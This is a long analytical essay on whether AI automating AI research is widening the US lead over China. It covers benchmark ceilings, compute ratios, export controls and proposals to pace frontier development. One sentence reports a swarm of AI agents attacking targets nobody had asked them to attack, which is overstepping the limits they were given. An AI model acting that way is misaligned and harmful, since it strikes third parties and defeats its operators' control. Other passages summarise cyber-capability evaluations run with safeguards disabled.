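The gap in hacking ability also seemed to be closing. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. But Kimi K3, which looked close to the American frontier on many benchmarks, did badly on the hardest hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts at writing an exploit, while the best American models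 did so in 20 of 41. Its overall score on that benchmark was 32%, against 76% for the leading American models, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

News reports mostly gave the gap as a percentage, and their figures suggested that China was catching up quickly. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 10–15% over the preceding year, 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October. Stanford University's April figure for the difference between the best models was similar, at 2.7 points. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) claimed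 in its headline that the gap was gone, but acknowledged in the text that new American models might restore some of it.

By November opinion had shifted. Freedom Frequency published Wang's estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. A nine-month lag would be towards the high end of the range recorded since 2023, but well within it. However, if progress has sped up by METR's all-developer acceleration factor of 1.4, even a constant seven-month lag would mean that the gap in effective compute had grown from 3.6-fold to about 6-fold.

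### Why scores can converge while abilities diverge

Many benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%, so a leader near the maximum can pull away without the gap in scores widening. Suppose the leader solves 75% of tasks and the follower 50%, which makes the leader's odds of success three times the follower's. If they improve to 99.5% and 95%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 4.5, but the leader's odds are now about ten times the follower's.

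In CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, the size of the gap with American models depends on the test. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on three tests of school mathematics, about the same as the best American models. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 42%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and Mythos Preview 80%.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, argues that models' abilities will converge, because extra compute improves a model's predictions by less and less. Suppose, as a made-up example, that every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of a model's avoidable prediction error. A leader with ten times the follower's compute then has an error of 0.90 when the follower's is 1. After ten further tenfold increases on both sides, the errors are 0.31 and 0.35, so the difference has shrunk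 by almost two thirds although the compute ratio is the same. By then, even unlimited effective compute would put the leader only 0.35 ahead.

So the loop could be running at full strength while prediction errors converged. Machines would still be designing better machines, as I. J. Good imagined, but the new ones would predict text only slightly better than everyone else's models.

Whether this would make the lead harmless depends on how small differences in error rates affect long tasks. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has an even chance at 693 steps. A difference of less than one point on a test of single steps can mean a tenfold difference in the length of task a model can complete. Real models can notice and correct mistakes, so the relationship is less simple, but the tests of Kimi K3 are consistent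 with this pattern. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

Score ceilings don't explain all of the apparent catching up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared two indexes in July. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which runs from 0 to 100, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, which has no maximum. When the analyst corrected the first index for its ceiling, Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster peak rates of progress than the American companies. Part of the reason may be that 58% of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which are popular targets that developers can train for directly.

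### Rival explanations

A rise in the compute ratio could also widen the gap, even without the loop. If the ratio between the companies doubled and nothing else changed, the gap on Epoch AI's index would grow by about 4 points, as much as it grew in late 2025. The ratio probably didn't double in those three months, but it may well have risen over a longer period, since Wang thinks the gap in chips is still widening and Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Without yearly compute figures for each company, nobody can subtract this effect.

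The crackdown on distillation could also explain any widening of the gap, especially in late 2026. In the earlier example with leaks, the follower's software lag settled at 8 months. If the crackdown slowed copying by a quarter, the lag would settle at almost 11 months, even though the leader's research would be no faster than before.

New methods can also speed up progress suddenly. Epoch AI found that the growth rate of the best index score almost doubled around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI did little AI research at that time. A later acceleration could therefore also come from a human idea, and the gap would widen until the other country adopted it.

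All these comparisons also use released models, but a commenter in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that the best internal model is the one that matters in a race of self-improvement. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. At that time, the best released American model scored 156 and the best Chinese one 148, so the gap was 8 points among released models but perhaps 13 counting Mythos Preview. Chinese developers presumably had unreleased models too, but there are no comparable scores for them.

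If American companies hold models back for longer, the public gap can shrink while the real one grows. The analyst thinks this explains much of Kimi K3's apparent success, because uncertainty about the law was delaying the release of American models with strong hacking or biological abilities. That may be right, but the same reasoning could be used to explain away any result. Claude Opus 5, one of the models Axios said might restore the American lead, came out eight days after Kimi K3 and scored slightly below Anthropic's previous best.

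### Is it too early to see the loop?

Even if the loop is real, its effect so far may be too small to detect in public data. In the earlier example where AI speeds up the leader more than the follower, the gap in effective compute doubles every year. This would add about 4 points a year to the gap on Epoch AI's index. But in the first seven months of 2026, the gap between the best released models ranged from 5 to 11 points, depending on who had released a model most recently. Each score is also uncertain by about 3 points in either direction.

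AI probably also helped less for most of the year than it did in November, so the flat record is weak evidence against the loop. But if the gap doubled every year for three years, it would grow by about 13 points, and a flat record over that period would be hard to reconcile with the loop.

### Measurements that could settle it

Better evidence would come from inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. The metrics are mainly meant to show whether safety research and human oversight can keep up, but some would also help test the loop. The table lists four useful measurements, the last of which is not among the 14.

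| Measurement | Result that would support the loop | Result that would count against it | Data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI, measured the same way at leader and follower | A clearly larger speed-up at the leader | An equal or larger speed-up at the follower | One leader, no follower |
| Trials that vary AI help and experiment compute separately | AI helps a lot even without extra chips | AI helps little without extra chips | None published |
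| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, by developer and date | The leader's requirement falls faster from late 2025 | Both fall at the same rate | Many Chinese models, few American ones |
| Time a follower needs to replicate a new method | It stays the same or grows as the leader speeds up | It shrinks as fast as the leader speeds up | A few famous cases |

### The same speed-up test at both ends

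METR's assessment of Anthropic would be far more useful here if somebody repeated it at DeepSeek or Moonshot. A Chinese company is unlikely to give an American organisation access to its unreleased models, but a Chinese evaluator could use the same method. A simpler substitute would be to ask staff in both countries the same survey questions, which is close to one of Chan and colleagues' metrics. People misjudge how much AI helps them, but the comparison could still be informative if they misjudge it equally in both countries.

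An equal speed-up in both countries would not entirely rule out the loop, because the loop can still widen a lead from extra chips. It would show, though, that American developers were not getting more out of AI than their Chinese competitors.

The public scores allow a crude version of this test. Between the start of October 2025 and the end of July 2026, the best American score rose by 12.5 points and the best Chinese score by 12.3. These gains are nearly equal, which counts slightly against the loop. But the result depends on one model that raised the best Chinese score in July. Up to the end of June, the Chinese gain was only 8.6 points.

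Comparing US companies with each other would remove some of the confusion, since they all face the same export rules. In scaling01's analysis, Anthropic's scores were rising by 18 points a year, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included, compared with 14 for OpenAI. The loop would predict this difference if Anthropic uses AI more heavily in its research. However, Z.ai's scores were also rising faster than OpenAI's, at 16 points a year, and Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster than OpenAI's, so its compute may have grown faster too.

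Separating these causes requires knowing how much of each company's compute goes to running AI models for its own research. Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute among their metrics and expect automation to shift it towards internal use. They suggest that governments collect these figures confidentially, potentially as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but would not help here, because they don't show the differences between companies.

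### Varying AI help and chips separately

A company could measure how far AI makes up for scarce experiments by running a trial with four groups of researchers. One group would get AI, one would get extra chips for experiments, one would get both, and one would get neither.

Suppose AI makes the researchers' labour ten times as productive, and the extra chips quadruple their experiment compute. Using the earlier formula with equal starting weights, AI multiplies research effort by the following amounts:

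| Elasticity (σ) | Effect of AI without extra chips | Effect of AI with extra chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bottleneck) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 (severe bottleneck) | 1.8 | 3.6 |

The difference between the two columns matters most. If AI is about equally useful with and without extra chips, AI labour can make up for missing experiments and the feedback loop can be strong. If it is twice as useful with extra chips, experiments are the bottleneck, and the gap between two developers should settle at a moderate level. This test would directly address the question that Whitfill and Wu's company data left open.

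Chan and colleagues propose trials that compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone. They rate these as only moderately feasible, mainly because skilled participants are expensive. Their design does not vary compute, but a company that already allocates chips to its teams could do so. Finding researchers who agree to work without AI would be harder. A trial of a few weeks also couldn't measure how fast ideas get harder to find, so it would be more useful for estimating α than r.

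### Compute needed for the same score

The most direct measure of software efficiency is the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of ability. Chan and colleagues include this metric and say it could be an industry average or a separate figure for each company, but only the company figures would help here.

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many leading Chinese models, whose weights are usually public, but of very few recent American ones. These are some of the models for which it has both an estimate and an index score:

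| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 146.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |
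| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

At face value, the Chinese models look more efficient. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 for about the same score. Less than six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of its score with about a ninth to a twelfth of the compute. We would expect the opposite if American software were far ahead.

But the numbers need several corrections. Epoch AI calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and thinks xAI's models are probably inefficient for their size. OpenAI had good reason to keep its best methods out of gpt-oss-120b, since it published the weights. Most importantly, the Chinese figures exclude the compute that went into any American model whose answers the developer trained on, so a follower that copies well will look very efficient.

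Comparing a developer's newer models with its older ones avoids some of these problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost 7 points higher than R1 with nearly the same compute, so DeepSeek's software, including whatever it copied, improved by the equivalent of about 8 points a year. The best American scores rose by 14 points a year, but training runs were also growing, and there are no public figures to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute.

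These models also came out before AI was helping much with AI research, or just as it began to, so they are a useful baseline but can't test whether the loop is at work. The same comparison for models from 2026 and 2027 would test this, if American developers disclosed their training compute at least to a government body such as CAISI.

### How long replication takes

Tracking how long the follower takes to copy the leader would show whether it can keep up if the leader speeds up. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher, a little over four months later. If the leader's research doubled in speed, the follower would have to cut that delay to about two months to keep the ratio from growing.

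Mythos Preview already provides a dated test of this kind. scaling01's extension of the Chinese trend line reaches the model's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% band from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. If a Chinese developer reaches that score early, the leader's faster research has not yet widened its lead. If none has reached it by the summer of 2027, the lag will be longer than any in Epoch AI's record. That would be consistent with the loop, but also with a shortage of chips or the loss of access to Claude's answers.

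Tracking individual methods would help tell these causes apart. A chip shortage should mostly delay methods that need large experiments, while the loss of distillation should mostly delay abilities that a follower can learn from a model's answers. If the loop is the main cause, the follower should replicate each method about as quickly as before but face a growing number of new ones. Researchers could start a list of methods from public technical reports, although it would miss whatever the leaders keep secret.

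## What does the argument imply for export controls and for slowing down?

American officials have to decide on chip exports before anyone can tell whether the feedback loop in AI research is widening the gap with China. Their advisers disagree about controls largely because they make different guesses about how strong the loop is and whether it will take effect before China can make enough of its own chips.

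### The case for locking in the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes the fullest case that the loop could make today's compute lead decisive. The company writes that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". It thinks the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the country stopped chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation. In the paper's other scenario, these loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, had already called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

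A lead of that size would require slower copying as well as more chips. In the earlier example with leaks, improvements took a year on average to reach the follower, whose software was 8 months behind, close to what observers estimate for China now. At the same research speeds, a software lag of 12 to 24 months would require improvements to take 18 months to three years to reach China. Anthropic asks for action against distillation, but improvements would still spread when researchers changed jobs and published papers.

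The AI Futures Project also wants strict controls, but its argument depends on when AI takes off. It expects the decisive period to be 2027–2028, when Chinese chipmakers will still be catching up. It thinks America could keep a strong lead through 2035 and beyond if controls are strictly enforced, but that under lax enforcement a slight lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If AI takes off only in the 2030s, the project agrees that China will be in a strong position.

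The project also doubts that two to four times as many human researchers would help China much. It bases this on modelling a thousandfold increase in research staff, all as good as the best human researchers, which found that scarce compute would limit the speed-up to 25-fold.

### The case for selling chips

In an October interview quoted in Carbonaro's *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (2026), Jensen Huang said of American policy towards the Chinese market: "I think we made a mistake. And this mistake is hard to unwind." He also pointed out that China has more AI researchers than any other nation. According to Rhodium Group, he and his allies expect tighter controls to speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American computing. Lawmakers questioned him in December, and The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways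 From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026) describes his answers as largely evasive.

This argument is strongest if AI speeds up research only gradually. Who supplies the world's computing in the 2030s would then matter much more than a few extra months of lead in 2028. A ban reserves the Chinese market for Chinese chipmakers, who can use the revenue to improve. Once they can meet the demand, the United States will have lost the sales and the leverage. Huang's point about researchers assumes that people will keep doing the research. If AI takes over most of it, China's advantage in people will shrink and its shortage of chips will matter more.

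The evidence on whether export controls make China more self-reliant in chips is mixed. Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so build the rival that Washington fears. He mentions a $47 billion Chinese chip fund from May 2024 and Beijing's efforts to stop its companies from buying Nvidia chips. But these facts could also mean that China wants its own chips whatever America sells. Anthropic says that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls. It cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

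Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia profits from sales to China, where the US government has let it sell its older H200 chip to approved customers since December 2025. Anthropic competes with the developers that the controls hold back. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading when it announced its own first steps towards slowing down in November, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Either company could still be right, but neither is a neutral source on how strong the loop is.

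### Counting AI workers

A third argument for keeping the compute lead doesn't need the loop at all. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 study of how efficiency gains spread, made it in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, and thought it would matter less than people feared. If AI systems work like remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many of them, in everything from drug discovery to AI research. (Heim's own chart gives the United States 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, which is closer to six times as many.)

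His forecast was too optimistic about China, since Chinese models were still months behind a year later, but his argument doesn't depend on that forecast. The argument also explains why export controls can work even if Chinese companies keep releasing good models. Training one model takes a small share of a country's chips, so a shortage mainly limits how many models a country can develop and how widely it can use them.

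Parrack argues that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5). The ratio would fall to 14 (7 units against 0.5) if China pooled its research compute in one project and four American companies each used as much to keep up with it.

A country also has to put its AI workers to use. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, China has slightly weaker models but gets more from them, because its government and companies adopt them faster. If the loop is strong, the leader's advantage is larger than its lead in chips, because its software is better too.

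### Rhodium's scenarios in a weak and a strong loop

Rhodium Group estimated how American policy could change the compute ratio. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies keep renting American compute, but through large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China also succeeds in expanding its chip production. Under strict enforcement, the government stops smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio in 2027 is then 12 instead of 6. By 2030 the ratio reaches 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows quickly.

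The growth equation converts these ratios into gaps in effective compute. Suppose the two countries have equally good software in 2027, American compute stays constant, American software initially doubles three times a year, and λ is 0.5. Suppose also that nothing leaks and that the ratio changes smoothly. In the weak-loop column, r is 1 and AI labour adds nothing because experiments are the bottleneck. In the strong-loop column, αr is 1 and AI labour has its full weight.

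| Policy and Chinese chip production | Compute ratio, 2027 to 2030 | Gap in 2030, weak loop | Gap in 2030, strong loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, fast growth | 7 to 3 | 8 | 82 |
| Transactional, slow growth | 7 to 5 | 16 | about 200 |
| Strict, fast growth | 12 to 5 | 19 | about 270 |
| Strict, slow growth | 12 to 17 | 86 | about 1,700 |

These figures treat each country as a single project, so they are too high for any pair of companies. Comparing the rows is more useful. If Chinese production grows slowly under either policy, strict enforcement makes the gap about five times as large with a weak loop and more than eight times as large with a strong one. If Chinese production grows quickly under either policy, strict enforcement makes the gap only two to three times as large.

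Huang's argument concerns a different pair of rows. If strict controls cause the fast growth in Chinese production, the choice is between strict enforcement with fast growth and a transactional policy with slow growth. Both end with a ratio of 5. The strict policy still leaves a slightly larger gap in 2030, because America had a bigger compute advantage in the preceding years. But by then China has a strong chip industry and may continue to catch up. So on Rhodium's numbers, the self-reliance objection is weak before 2030 but could be strong afterwards.

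Copying would make the strong loop behave much more like the weak one. If improvements take a year on average to reach China, the strong-loop gap settles at about 7 for a compute ratio of 3, 16 for a ratio of 5 and 82 for a ratio of 17. An early surge in the compute ratio then has little lasting effect.

American policy moved towards strict enforcement in November. A Commerce Department rule ended Chinese developers' access to American chips in overseas data centres and restricted Chinese chip designers' use of foreign factories. Rhodium Group still considers a muddled middle path most likely, because Washington fears retaliation and technology executives' influence in the White House comes and goes.

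### When revenue buys the next chips

So far only policy has changed the ratio, but the leader's revenue from AI could raise it too. Sytsma (2026) models this second loop in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower's own policies can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter.

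Sytsma's model follows the gaps in technology, in the use of AI across the economy and in hardware. Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. The income from both pays for hardware, which allows still wider use. With new letters to avoid confusion, and with the gaps measured in logarithms, his equation for hardware is

yearly change in hardware gap = a + b × (income gap) + c × (hardware gap).

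Here b measures how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. If c is negative, a hardware gap shrinks by itself, for example because the follower catches up in chipmaking. Suppose a is zero, a fifth of the hardware gap would disappear each year by itself, and every doubling of the hardware ratio raises the income ratio by half a doubling. The compute ratio then grows if b is above 0.4, because at 0.4 the extra income adds back 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the gap each year, which only offsets the fifth that disappears.

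Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely different input values. In some, knowledge spread quickly enough for the follower to catch up, while in others even a modest early lead grew into economic dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance, but reinvestment alone could also produce it. The follower had a better chance of stopping the reinvestment loop than of stopping an intelligence explosion already under way, and did much better if it acted early.

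The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it, so the results show what could happen, not how likely it is. But the first steps of this loop are already visible. As Dan Wang notes in Freedom Frequency, American developers can earn far more than Chinese ones and use the money to attract engineers. Export controls strengthen the effect, because Chinese developers' income buys them fewer and worse chips. A weak research loop therefore doesn't guarantee that the gap will stop growing.

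### What a waiting period costs

Amodei supports strict export controls and also wants to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also worried about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought "an extra year or two" for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, a limit that Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?* On this view, export controls allow a longer slowdown, because a larger lead gives America more time to work on safety.

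In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days. It also delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

Some progress continues during the wait because researchers carry on with the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026) got similar results from the project's modelling in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week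 training delay would gain only two or three days, since other research continues.

None of these delays comes close to Amodei's extra year or two. Each day of waiting adds about two days of delay, so a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost absurdly inadequate.

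For the race, it also matters how much of the divergence the wait removes. The growth equation gives a rough answer if the leader's AI researchers always run on software from before the wait. When αr equals 1, the leader's growth rate becomes

g = g₀ × (S before the wait ÷ S now)^(αλ),

where g₀ is its growth rate without a wait. Take the earlier example with nine times the compute, full feedback, λ = 0.5 and no copying. The next table shows how much the wait reduces the difference between the two sides' doublings per year, if only the leader waits.

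| Wait | Leader 3 doublings a year, follower 1 | Leader 6, follower 2 | Leader 30, follower 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6% | 11% | 38% |
| 60 days | 21% | 35% | 81% |
| 90 days | 28% | 45% | 93% |

At the speeds in the first column, a 60-day wait makes the gap triple each year instead of quadrupling. A fixed wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one, which fits Amodei's description of it as a "control rod". So a rule that only slightly reduces America's divergence from China now could eliminate most of it later, if China doesn't adopt the same rule. With a weak loop, the wait barely reduces the divergence, but it also slows AI down very little.

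Slowing down shrinks the leader's lead by less if the follower copies from the leader, because the follower slows down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil or steal. In the example with leaks, a 60-day wait shortens the follower's software lag from 8 months to a little over 7. If China carried on as before, Gould and Bostock's full 126-day delay would use up between half and two thirds of a six- to nine-month lead.

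Anthropic promised not to use a new model for its own capabilities research during the wait. If it sold the model before the wait ended, a rival could use it for research first. This is unlikely with a 14-day wait, because companies usually hold models back for longer than that, but some models would be released before a 90-day wait ended. An American law could bind American customers, but not Chinese developers with fraudulent accounts.

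### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack thinks it can, because he sees America's compute advantage as worth several years and its research lead as worth only a few months. He defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by limiting the compute that companies spend on it, while they continue to sell and use AI. If a leading American company has 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's compute, it could match the Chinese company's research with 29% of its own research budget. With 57%, it would have twice the Chinese company's research compute and make progress about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead in effective compute would then grow from 3.5 times to 4.7 times in a year, instead of to 6.5 times at full speed, and it could spend the remaining 43% of its research budget on safety and security.

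Pacing might set companies back even less than that. Parrack notes that OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, so a steadier pace might be about as fast as rushing. Slower research would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. If they kept selling AI, they would still have revenue to buy chips, so Sytsma's second loop would continue.

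Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and America couldn't. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, for example, a single Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American one has 15–20%. The American project is then only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese one at full speed, and would fall behind if it used 29% of its budget.

The controls might also fail while America was slowing down. If the national ratio fell from 9 to 3, as in Rhodium's least favourable case, and the company ratio fell in proportion, the leading company would have less than 1.2 times its rival's compute. It would then be only about 8% faster, which leaves almost no room to slow down. Someone who wants to slow down for safety therefore has more reason to want strict controls than someone who only wants to win the race. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz,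 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills to tighten the controls.

America could also lose its software lead without noticing, since nobody measures research speed inside Chinese companies. As long as America kept more chips, it could speed up again and regain that lead. But that might be too late if China had already used a better model for something irreversible, such as a successful attack on American infrastructure.

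Some critics reject pacing by a few months. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, argues that America should accelerate because it must not lose its lead once AI builds AI. Lifland instead wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

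The loop makes such an agreement harder to design. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks America should be prepared to threaten China with throttling, and to give up throttling in exchange for pacing by both sides. If the loop is strong, a treaty that only froze the compute ratio would leave China further behind every year, so China would have more reason to accept limits on research speed or on the models themselves.

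A strong loop also gives China more reason to act early. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group at the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. Taiwan makes most of the world's best AI chips, so a war there could end the compute lead that the American strategy depends on.
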